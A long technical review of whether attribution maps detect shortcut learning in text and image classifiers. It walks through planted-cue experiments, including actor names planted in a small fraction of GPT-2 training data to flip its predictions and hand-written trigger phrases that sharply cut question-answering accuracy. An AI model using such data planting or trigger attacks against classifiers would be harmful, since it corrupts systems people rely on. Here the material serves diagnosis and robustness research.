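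They did run one for numeric ratings. They trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that contain a rating. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions. Inverting it, so that 8 became 2, changed 34%, and giving positive reviews a 1 and negative reviews a 10 changed 38%. The plain gradient placed a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 64% of the reviews, and Integrated Gradients did so in 78%. The model did rely on this shortcut, and the method usually found it, although placing a number among the top five tokens is easier than ranking it first.

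The ratings also show that a token's colour isn't enough to predict the effect of an edit. Integrated Gradients coloured a number in most reviews, but deleting the rating seldom changed the label. The deletion lowered the probability of the predicted class in 83% of the reviews, so the rating usually contributed to the prediction without determining it.

In a user study, nine graduate students tried to identify shortcuts that Pezeshkpour and colleagues had planted in IMDB reviews using neutral adjectives, first names and pronouns. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could test their own inputs. The students identified 31.6% of the shortcuts with Integrated Gradients, 3.7% with only the most influential training examples, and 47.0% with a combined method that marks important words within those examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues proposed the combined method themselves,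 and nine participants are too few to rank the methods firmly.

### How far the planted results carry

Bastings and colleagues recommend using gradient length for BERT when the suspected shortcut is a simple combination of tokens. Their evidence supports this for shortcuts like the ones they planted, but those differ from most real shortcuts in several ways.

The planted tokens predicted the label perfectly. A real rating or negation word often predicts it but is sometimes wrong, so a classifier has reason to weigh it against other words. The planted tokens also had no meaning and did not appear in BERT's original training. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between a token's embedding and the baseline, so an unusually short or long embedding for a new token could change its rank. The shortcuts were also lexical (carried by particular tokens), and Bastings and colleagues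 recommend repeating the protocol for shortcuts based on syntax or on overlap between sentences.

Every number also comes from one training run and one saved model. The contrast between 0.99 and 0.29 for BERT appears across datasets and is too large to attribute to chance. A smaller difference, such as the one between Integrated Gradients (0.71) and LIME (0.78) on one dataset, might disappear with another random seed.

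Precision at k also doesn't measure false alarms. It is high when a map ranks the shortcut first in texts that contain one, but some token ranks first in every text, including those without a shortcut. The classifiers trained on the original data could serve as a control. If gradient length also picks out "zeroa" in a model that never learned the rule, its high precision means less. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

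Some methods already rely on high-attribution tokens being shortcuts. *DBR* (2025), which tries to reduce bias in language classifiers, computes Integrated Gradients for each training text and treats the top-scoring tokens as the shortcut. This method would label "awful" a shortcut in many negative reviews. Judging by the BERT results, the top-scoring tokens could also miss a real shortcut about half the time, depending on the baseline.

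### Actor names and attention heads

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural cue. They cut IMDB reviews down to two sentences and replaced actors' names so that one name appeared only in positive training texts and another only in negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily. They then trained GPT-2, a left-to-right language model, to classify the reviews by answering "A" for negative or "B" for positive.

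Very few examples were enough. With the names in 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training texts, accuracy on the test reviews was:

| Reviews | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Inserting the name that contradicts the review lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. When the names appeared in 1% of the training texts, GPT-2 got almost all such reviews wrong. Even at a frequency of 0.1%, a name that matched its label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

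Eshuijs and colleagues then traced how the name affects GPT-2's answer. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name, and copied the activity of individual components from the neutral run into the planted one. A large change in the answer means that the component carries the name's effect. The important components were a few attention heads in the last layers, which copy information from earlier tokens to the position where GPT-2 gives its answer. These heads use information from the first layers, which process the name itself.

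To check this, Eshuijs and colleagues copied the route's activity from runs with the "bad" name into runs with a neutral one. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the "bad" name was in the text. The route therefore carries much of the shortcut's effect, but not all.

Their attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), follows the same route backwards:

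HTA(i) = Σₕ Aₕ(i) × Dₕ(i)

The sum runs over the heads that push the answer strongly towards either label. Aₕ(i) is how strongly head h attends to token i from the answer position. Dₕ(i) is how much the information head h would copy from token i shifts the difference between the two labels' logits. The method needs one run of the model and no gradients.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with Integrated Gradients and LIME by inserting either the planted "bad" name or a random one into 1,000 positive reviews and measuring how well each method's score for the name separated planted names from random ones. HTA and LIME did better than Integrated Gradients at the frequencies tested, and HTA left the clearest gap between the two kinds of name. Unlike precision at k, this comparison penalises a method that highlights every name.

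Integrated Gradients may have been at a disadvantage, since the paper gives settings for LIME but not the baseline for Integrated Gradients. HTA also had an advantage because its design came from studying this shortcut. In a review that ended in "4/10", HTA scored "10" highest and Integrated Gradients scored "annoy" highest, but nobody changed the rating to test which method was right.

The heads did pass a direct test. Switching them off cut the average loss caused by a contradictory name from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with the original actors by less than 1 point. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that HTA may mislead when a model does use context. The full stop at the end of a sentence can hold information about all the words before it, and HTA would then credit the full stop.

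### Following a shortcut through training

An attribution map can depend on when training stopped. In *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification*, Hu, Kong and Tu (2023) planted shortcuts of four consecutive tokens and computed Integrated Gradients for BERT with a mask baseline and 200 steps. On SST-2, 72.9% of the top four tokens by attribution belonged to the shortcut after one pass through the training data, and 66.2% after nine. On CoLA, a dataset about whether sentences are grammatical, the figure fell from 99.7% to 86.3%.

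Hu and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn the planted tokens first because they are easy to learn, and later also learn to use the rest of the text. If so, the lower precision may partly reflect a real change in the classifier, because the planted tokens would no longer be the only ones an attribution map should highlight.

In January 2026, Dhayalkar, in *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026), proposed tracking such changes directly. After each pass through the training data, he computes attribution maps for the same 500 validation texts, takes absolute values and compares each map with the previous one. The drift after pass t is

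Dₜ = average over texts of (1 − ρₜ)

where ρₜ is the rank correlation between the maps after passes t − 1 and t. The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the earliest pass from which the average drift over two consecutive passes is no higher than the median drift of the whole run. Integrated Gradients would fit this scheme, but the experiments use gradient × input.

Dhayalkar trained two small variants of BERT for five passes on SST-2 and on a question-answering task, with three random seeds each. The stabilisation point was pass 3 in every run, with or without a planted shortcut. The definition almost guarantees this result, though he takes it as evidence that explanations settle early. Five passes give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, their median is (D₃ + D₄)/2. The average of D₂ and D₃ is above that median, and the average of D₃ and D₄ equals it, so the stabilisation point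 is always pass 3.

For the shortcut experiment, he put a special token matching the label in front of each training text with 80% probability. The share of attribution on this token peaked around pass 3, while accuracy on clean validation texts stayed high. The shortcut still affected accuracy, which peaked about 1 to 4 points lower than in the runs without planted tokens.

Dhayalkar interprets the token's growing share of attribution as growing reliance on it. The experiment doesn't measure reliance separately, so it can't show whether the two rose together. A separate measure would be to put the "positive" token in front of negative texts after each pass and count how many predictions change.

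## Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

The researchers who planted "zeroa" and "onea" knew which tokens a good map should highlight. A developer who suspects that a newly trained classifier relies on, for example, ratings can compute maps for reviews that end in "7/10". Discovering an unsuspected shortcut is harder, because the developer has to choose texts and notice something wrong in their maps without knowing what to look for.

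The main study of this problem, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), uses images. It describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the pictures. The study tests whether attribution maps would reveal this to her.

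### Networks with a planted defect

Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals: a small "MGH" hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal marked one class in the training data. For example, one network sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, and the pre-puberty X-rays in its training set had the tag. The other tasks were grading arthritis in knees and recognising ten dog breeds.

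A network might not use a planted signal, so the researchers measured reliance with a "spurious score". They took signal-free images that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured the fraction whose prediction switched to the marked class. If adding the tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 out of 100 X-rays, the score is 0.9. They counted networks with a score above 0.85 as defective and required normal networks to score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

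They then compared pairs of maps with the structural similarity index, the patch-by-patch measure from the randomisation tests. There were three comparisons:

- Known signal: the defective network's map of a tagged image against a "guilty" map, which colours only the tag. A high value is good.
- Unknown signal: the defective network's map against the normal network's map, for an image without the tag. A high value is bad, because the engineer would see nothing unusual.
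- False alarm: the same two networks' maps for an image with the tag. A high value is bad, because the normal network looks as guilty as the defective one. A variant compares the normal network's map directly with the guilty map.

These are the results for the hospital tag:

| Comparison | Bone age, SmoothGrad | Bone age, Integrated Gradients | Dogs, SmoothGrad | Dogs, Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
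| Known signal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Normal network against guilty map | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Unknown signal | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

As a rule of thumb, the paper treats similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On tagged hand X-rays, the defective networks' maps were moderately similar to the guilty map, but so were the SmoothGrad maps of networks that did not rely on the tag. With Integrated Gradients, the defective networks scored 0.67 and the normal ones 0.46. That difference is more than six standard errors, so the method separates the two kinds of network on average, but an engineer with a single network has no such average to compare it with. On the dog photographs, the two kinds hardly differed, and with plain gradients the normal networks' maps were closer to the guilty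 map (0.76) than the defective networks' maps were (0.71).

The known-signal values may understate how faithful the maps are. The guilty map is based on the assumption that a defective network uses only the tag. A high spurious score shows that adding the tag usually overrides the rest of the picture, but the bones may still influence the network's output. If they do, a faithful map would highlight them too.

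### Colour on a tag the network doesn't rely on

A map can highlight a tag for several reasons even when the tag hardly ever changes a prediction. The spurious score counts only changed labels, so the tag may still shift a normal network's logit without changing the label. Colour also shows the score of each pixel, not the total for a region. Suppose a tag of 100 pixels raises the logit by 0.3 and a hand of 10,000 pixels raises it by 3. The average tag pixel then scores 0.003, ten times the hand's average of 0.0003, so the tag looks more important even though it contributes a tenth as much to the logit.

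Integrated Gradients adds another problem because its multiplier for each pixel grows with the pixel's difference from a baseline. Adebayo and colleagues set every baseline pixel to its minimum value, which usually means a black picture. White letters are as different from black as pixels can be, so they get the largest possible multiplier.

The similarity index may also exaggerate the false alarms. If two patches are both blank, the variances and covariance in its formula are 0, so the factor containing them is C/C = 1. The guilty map is blank everywhere except at the tag, so any map with large blank areas partly matches it. Some of the 0.53 may come from these shared blank areas rather than from a highlighted tag. The difference between normal and defective networks is therefore more informative than either value alone.

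Picking the method that best finds the tag doesn't solve the problem. Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal value on the hand X-rays (0.81), but its maps of normal networks were also the most similar to the guilty map (0.61).

### Maps of inputs without the cue

An attribution map can only highlight what is in the input. If an X-ray has no tag, the defective network has to classify it using something else, such as the bones, and the map will highlight that. As with the blackbird, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns exactly 0 to an empty black corner, even if the network's output depends on whether a tag is there.

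*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM's map of that picture could not show the patch, but a map of the most influential training image showed it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of untagged images don't reveal the defect, but their unknown-signal values support this less strongly than the paper suggests. Values of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity under their rule, so the two networks' maps did differ. But the engineer sees only one of the two maps and can't tell what a normal map would look like. The electrocardiogram study found that networks that differ only in their random seed also produce different maps.

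A developer therefore has to read maps of inputs that contain the cue, and a random sample may include none if the cue is rare. If 2% of texts contain it, 50 random texts have a 64% chance of including at least one. The actors' names that misled GPT-2 appeared in 0.3% of training texts, and at that rate the chance is only 14%. The developer also has to choose which class to compute the map for, and Adebayo and colleagues advise using the class that the suspected signal favours.

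### A cue without a place of its own

For the blurred background, even knowing the signal didn't help. On the hand X-rays, the similarity to the guilty map was 0.20 for SmoothGrad and 0.19 for Integrated Gradients, and on the dog photographs it was 0.30 and 0.31. (The appendix also lists 0.84 and 0.49 for the bone-age blur networks under a differently named measure, so the size of the failure is uncertain.)

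Even a map that coloured the whole background would not show which feature the network was using. It might be the blur, the colour of the grass or the outline of the dog. In text, formal style and length are similar cues.

### Forcing a network to use one feature

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) left a network nothing to rely on except an alteration they had made. They randomly relabeled photographs of two bird species, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. Then they altered only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. On a large test set, a network can do much better than 50% only by using the alteration.

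They also counted the absence of the alteration as evidence. A network can label a picture negative because the watermark is missing, and a correct map would then colour the area where a watermark could have been. For each picture, they measured the share of total absolute attribution inside the area the alteration could affect. For a near-perfect network, this share should be close to 100%.

They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration: blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, and a watermark. Accuracy was above 95% in 70 of the runs. None of the five attribution methods, which included SmoothGrad, consistently put nearly all of the attribution in the altered area. When that area covered 40% of the picture, the best method, GradientSHAP, put 69% of the attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random map.

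Zhou and colleagues tested GradientSHAP, which approximates Integrated Gradients, rather than Integrated Gradients itself, and used the entire test set as baselines. GradientSHAP's result somewhat supports path-based methods, though it varied a good deal with the kind of alteration.

Maps often revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues think that the networks detect watermarks and default to the negative label when there is none. GradientSHAP also did better on watermarks in larger type, but people trying to discover a shortcut need the most help with cues they can barely see.

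### What readers do with the maps

The similarity index doesn't measure whether a person would notice anything, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Half of the participants, chosen at random, were warned about possible spurious signals.

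Participants saw either SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. A control group saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings, with an asterisk where the paper reports a statistically significant result:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
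| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With SmoothGrad, the median for defective models was 3 whether or not participants had received a warning, compared with 4 in the control group. The difference was significant only without the warning, which is odd because a warning should make defects easier to spot. The lack of significance with the warning doesn't prove that the maps had no effect, since 200 people divided among several groups may be too few to detect a modest one. Because the tests compared means, SmoothGrad's result for normal models can be significant even though its median of 4 matched the unwarned control group's.

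A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, so at least half the participants did not reject the defective model. The maps seem to have made people less confident in it without convincing them it was unfit for use. The comparison with the normal model is a little more encouraging, because warned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the normal model above the defective one, while those who saw only predictions did the opposite.

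Only TCAV with a warning led to a median below the midpoint of the scale. Someone has to name a concept before TCAV can test for it, so this result shows success at confirming a suspected shortcut, not at discovering an unknown one.

Later reader studies suggest two reasons for caution. Participants in *When more precision is worse* (2026), a study with concept-based explanations, did not seem to notice when a system used irrelevant background features as well as relevant ones. Many real shortcuts work this way, with the classifier using both the rating and the praise. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a control group saw maps of what stands out in a picture, which had nothing to do with the classifier. This group became worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who saw no maps.

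### Discoveries credited to maps

People sometimes find unexpected shortcuts with attribution maps. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, argues that faithful maps of a biased model can help people diagnose the bias. This is plausible, but it assumes the maps are faithful and a reader recognises the bias.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks," the 2017 paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, describes a classifier that predicted what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. For a question about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish, the paper reports that the classifier used "charles" as a trigger for the yes/no class. Nobody had told the researchers to look for that name, so they got a new hypothesis from the map.

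However, the paper describes no edit that tests whether the model relies on "charles". The question begins with "did", which is a much better sign of a yes/no question and may have been enough by itself. As with the redundant cues, "charles" could have a positive score even if replacing it with another name never changed a prediction.

The best-known discovery has stronger support. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model based on Fisher vectors. Both did very well on a standard set of photographs. For some horse pictures, the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's maps highlighted the lower left corner. That corner contained a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures and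 that nobody had noticed before.

They then edited pictures and confirmed that the older model relied on the tag, as the map had suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the older model's "horse" score much weaker but had almost no effect on the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The tag was also an easy shortcut to find because it was visible, stayed in one place and had no plausible connection to horses. It appeared in one in five horse pictures, so a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including it. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, so the discovery doesn't show that Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad would have revealed the tag.

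Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program called SpRAy to find a second shortcut, which they had missed when reading the maps for all 20 classes themselves. SpRAy groups similar maps so that a person can examine each group. Their neural network accepted only square images, so they padded the borders of the others, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding. Changing the padding strongly affected its predictions. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) continues this work by studying whether inspectors can use groups of images that share a shortcut to find the riskiest parts of a test set.

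Computers can also do the first round of inspection. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) delete one of an image's 196 patches at a time and record how far the classifier's confidence falls. They divide the largest fall from deleting a patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall from deleting one inside it, and treat a ratio above 1 as a sign of a shortcut.

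This led Kang and colleagues to watermarks in ImageNet photographs. When they looked through several hundred images, many with high ratios, they also found incorrect bounding boxes and objects as small as a ping-pong ball. A high ratio can therefore be a false alarm, and they acknowledge they have not validated their scores against known shortcuts.

It is hard to say how often maps lead to discoveries, because people seldom publish audits that found nothing. Adebayo and colleagues add that in many reported successes, somebody already knew of or suspected the signal.

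### From pictures to text

Some of these limits apply directly to text. A map can't highlight a rating that isn't in the text, and one token with a high attribution can stand out more than a theme spread over 50 words.

The measurements are harder to transfer to text. The structural similarity index compares neighbouring pixels and has no obvious equivalent for tokens. SpRAy compares where the attribution falls in each image, but the same word can appear anywhere in a text, so a text version might have to group maps by their top tokens. Texts also rarely come with anything like a bounding box to separate relevant words from irrelevant ones.

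Zhou and colleagues ran one experiment on text with a cue few people would suspect. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were random, an LSTM classifier could reach its accuracy of over 97% only by using the articles. Attention weights set how much each word's internal representation contributes to the prediction. Articles received 8.6% of the total weight and made up 7.9% of the words, so someone reading the weights would have had almost no reason to suspect the articles. Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients rather than attention weights, might do better on the same classifier.

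The closest thing to a reader study for text is the small one in which students, who knew there was something to find, looked for planted shortcuts in film reviews. Nobody seems to have tested how often smoothed Integrated Gradients raises false alarms on text, or whether readers who hadn't been warned would notice a shortcut in its maps.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned method before any real audit by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it. For text, the beer reviews would be a good choice, because a map that highlights "the" is easy to dismiss as noise.

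## Testing a suspected shortcut by changing the input

An attribution map can suggest a shortcut nobody had suspected, but confirming it takes an experiment on the classifier. The maps that Sundararajan and colleagues computed for their question classifier highlighted "total number" in questions that ask for a number, which is a sensible cue, but they also highlighted "charles". Replacing "charles" with another name in a hundred questions and counting how many predictions change would show whether the classifier depends on that name.

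### The steps of a test

1. Compute maps for a random sample of texts. For each token, find the share of the texts containing it in which it is among the top five.
2. State the suspected pattern as a rule that a program can check, such as "a number from 0 to 10 followed by '/10'".
3. Edit the pattern out of texts that contain it and into texts that don't, keeping the correct label the same.
4. Make control edits of the same size that leave the pattern alone.
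5. Compare the predictions before and after each edit, both the labels and the probabilities.
6. Repeat the comparison on texts where the pattern and the correct label disagree.

Steps 3 to 6 should use new texts, because a pattern picked for standing out in one sample will usually look weaker in the next. A developer who tests twenty patterns at the 5% significance level should also expect one to pass by chance, even if none has any effect.

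The rule in step 2 has to be general enough to cover categories of words as well as individual words. Zhou and colleagues planted a cue in Yelp reviews by adding a sentence saying where the reviewer wrote them, with countries more common in reviews with high ratings and cities in those with low ones. When they reversed the correlation, BERT's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 38.1%, although none of the place names in the test had appeared in training, so BERT had learned to use the categories. A developer who suspected "France" and replaced it with "Spain" might see no change, because both are countries, and wrongly conclude that the classifier wasn't using a shortcut.

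Step 6 matters because texts that agree with the pattern seldom reveal whether a model relies on it. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that models such as BERT can learn from a small number of training examples that contradict a pattern, but still fail when there are too few of them.

### A rating phrase in film reviews

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer computes maps for 2,000 film reviews. In 240 of the 320 reviews that contain a rating, part of the rating is among the top five tokens. The developer then collects 800 new reviews that the classifier labels correctly, 400 positive ones with ratings of at least 7/10 and 400 negative ones without a rating, and edits them:

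| Edit | Reviews | Predictions that changed | Average change in the correct label's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the rating | Positive | 5% | −4 points |
| Delete another phrase of the same length | Positive | 2% | −1 point |
| Change the rating to "3/10" | Positive | 38% | −35 points |
| Change another number, such as the running time | Positive | 1.5% | −1 point |
| Add "8/10" | Negative | 30% | −27 points |
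| Add "104 minutes" | Negative | 2% | −1 point |

Deleting the rating changes the prediction more often than the control edit does, by 3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The praise is usually enough to keep the prediction the same without the rating. But changing the rating to "3/10" changes the prediction more often than its control does by 36.5 points, with a margin of about 5, so a contradictory rating often overrides the praise. Testing only deletion would have badly underestimated the classifier's reliance on the rating.

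The edit with the larger effect is also more questionable, because some readers may no longer call a glowing review positive once it ends in "3/10". The classifier's changed prediction could therefore be correct. To check, the developer should ask people to label a sample of the edited reviews without telling them the original labels.

Real reviews in which the rating and the label disagree avoid this problem. For example, a negative review may complain that a film doesn't deserve its "8/10" average. Suppose the developer finds 60 such reviews, and the classifier labels 33 of them correctly as written and 53 after the developer deletes the quoted rating. The correct labels aren't in doubt, and the rating causes mistakes on texts that people actually wrote.

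### When the map and the edits disagree

Suppose the same maps also put "Nolan" among the top five tokens in 70% of the reviews that mention him. The developer replaces the name with "the director" in 200 reviews and adds it to 200 others, and no prediction changes. The true rate of changed predictions is therefore probably below 1.5% for each set, so the director's name does not decide the label, despite its high attribution. The name may still shift the logit a little, which the average change in probability would show. Its score may also come from gradients at embeddings that match no real word.

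A classifier can also rely on a feature that gets a low attribution. Suppose a classifier adds 0.8 × (r − 6) to the logit for a rating of r out of 10, and treats a missing rating like a 6. If a review ends in "6/10" and the baseline represents a missing rating, the rating as a whole gets an attribution of 0. If the rest of the review gives a logit of 1, the probability of "positive" is 73%. Changing the rating to "2/10" lowers it to 10%, and changing it to "10/10" raises it to 98.5%. The attribution is correct as a comparison with a missing rating, but the developer wanted to know how other ratings would affect the prediction.

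### Trigger words in question answering

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used Integrated Gradients to find weaknesses in three question-answering systems, then edited the inputs to exploit them. The first system answers questions about pictures by choosing from the 3,000 most common answers. Their baseline kept the picture and emptied the question, so all the attribution went to the words. Generic words such as "how", "what" and "there" often scored high, while nouns often scored close to zero. The system correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and gave the same answer when asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

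They then wrote phrases from the high-scoring generic words and put them in front of the questions. As controls, they used phrases made of low-scoring words:

| Phrase in front of the question | Type | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High-scoring words | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High-scoring words | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High-scoring words | 31.7% |
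| "tell me" | Control | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | Control | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Control | 49.8% |

Combining the three attacks lowered accuracy to 19%, and combining the three controls lowered it to 46.9%. The fairest single comparison is between the attack "in not many words" and the control "answer this for me", which are both four words long. The control lowered accuracy by 11 points, so some of the drop comes from simply adding words. The attack, which uses high-scoring words, lowered it by 17 points more than the control did.

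The second system answers questions about tables by selecting a sequence of operations. Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3% with four attack phrases combined and to 27.1% with two control phrases. Two of the attack phrases alone lowered accuracy to 5.6%, so the gap is not explained just by four phrases having more chances to cause an error than two.

The system that answers questions about pictures kept more than half of its accuracy with every word except "color" deleted from all the questions. Most of that accuracy came from guessing from the picture, since the system kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all.

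Mudrakarta and colleagues concede that their attacks may seem unrealistic, since few users begin a question with "in not a lot of words". They also wrote the phrases by hand. The later *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) uses handwritten phrases too. The controls show that words with high attributions disrupt the systems more than words with low ones, but not that Integrated Gradients was necessary, because a list of the most common question words might have produced equally effective phrases.

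### Frequent words as suspects

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, compared attributions with statistics of the training data. They measured the association between a word w and a label y as

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

The measure has two factors, how often the word and the label occur together and how much the word raises the probability of the label. The researchers treated the top 5% of words on this measure as likely shortcuts. The word with the highest Integrated Gradients score was in this group for 25.3% of the training examples in MultiNLI and 10.8% in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They concluded that the classifiers rely too much on such words.

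The percentages are hard to interpret without a chance level, which the main results don't include. The first factor favours common words, so the top 5% includes stop words, punctuation and numbers as well as "not". Common words make up much of any text, so a word picked at random might also fall in the top 5% a quarter of the time.

The attributions are also unusual. Du and colleagues computed them only for the layers on top of BERT, using BERT's output vectors as the input. Each of those vectors already combines information from the whole text, so a high score at "not" may partly reflect other words. They also took the length of each attribution vector, which discards the sign.

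They didn't edit the suspected words. For example, they blame the number "18" for a wrong prediction of entailment, but they could easily have checked this by swapping in another number. In their one test with an inserted pattern, they planted the cue themselves, putting a rare kind of quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples before training DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When every test hypothesis had the mark, the classifier labelled all of them "entailment". This is much stronger evidence of reliance than the 25.3%, and it required no attribution map.

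### Words that matter in only one dataset

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, look for tokens that are important in one dataset and unimportant in another. "Great" should matter in reviews of films and restaurants alike, but "Spielberg" only in reviews of films. Their method has three steps:

1. Rank tokens by average importance across a dataset. The main version uses BERT's attention weights, and a variant uses Integrated Gradients.
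2. Keep the tokens whose importance drops most in a second dataset.
3. Replace each remaining token with synonyms, and keep it as a suspect only if the classifier's accuracy changes enough.

The third step is meant to remove words such as "delicious", which appears mainly in restaurant reviews but legitimately indicates a positive one.

For each of the top 50 tokens, three crowd workers said whether the word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. For SST-2, the share they judged to be shortcuts rose from 2% after the first step to 4% after the second and 32% after the third. For Yelp, it rose from 18% to 30% and then 56%. Using Integrated Gradients instead of attention gave final shares of 34% for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp, so the choice of method made little difference.

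However, the crowd workers judged only whether a word was relevant to the task. They couldn't tell whether the classifier used it, so a harmless token that the classifier ignored would still count as a success. Evidence of reliance has to come from the synonym edits, which can suggest reliance that isn't there or miss reliance that is. In one example, replacing "bread" with "loaf" in "keep bread I made fresh" changed the prediction from negative to positive, but the edit also made the sentence less natural, which may have contributed. A classifier can also learn a set of synonyms as one shortcut. When Zhou and colleagues planted 15 phrases similar to "honestly" in texts labelled with emotions, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 50.2% once they reversed the correlation. Replacing "honestly" with "frankly speaking" might leave such a classifier's prediction unchanged.

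Comparing datasets also misses any shortcut that both contain. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that datasets built with similar annotation methods often share biases. Negation words predict contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so they would look like legitimate evidence in a comparison of the two.

### Finding candidates without maps

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, finds candidate shortcuts with a language model, GPT-4o, instead of attribution maps. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks for it. On MultiNLI, it proposed 625 patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code, kept the patterns whose link with a label also appeared in separate data, and selected the top ten.

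GPT-4o then edits real examples to remove each pattern. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited text without access to the intended answer. A pattern counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

They confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts for three random seeds. Some examples, with the average changes for BERT:

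| Pattern | Associated label | Edited pairs | Average change | Confirmed for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than two words shared by premise and hypothesis | Entailment | 106 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 93 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 421 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
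| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava have only weak evidence for their conclusion that neither model uses the last pattern. The average change for this pattern was almost as large as for negation words, which passed the test, but the pattern had only 27 pairs. They calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so BERT may still use the pattern.

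On sentiment, they confirmed none of the five patterns they could test on SST-2 or the eight on IMDB, using one BERT model per dataset. The average changes were below 1 point. They expected this because the patterns were opinion words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which they don't count as shortcuts. But these edits can't show that BERT ignores "terrible". The edited review has to stay negative, so it still contains other criticism, which the classifier can use to predict the same label. None of the ten IMDB candidates was a rating, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues had shown that a BERT classifier can rely on ratings. The result therefore applies only to the patterns they tested and to this kind of edit.

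On toxic comments, all ten patterns passed for both models. Removing identity terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. The largest drop, about 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot". By Ravuru and Srivastava's argument about sentiment words, insults are part of what toxicity means, so it is odd to call them a shortcut.

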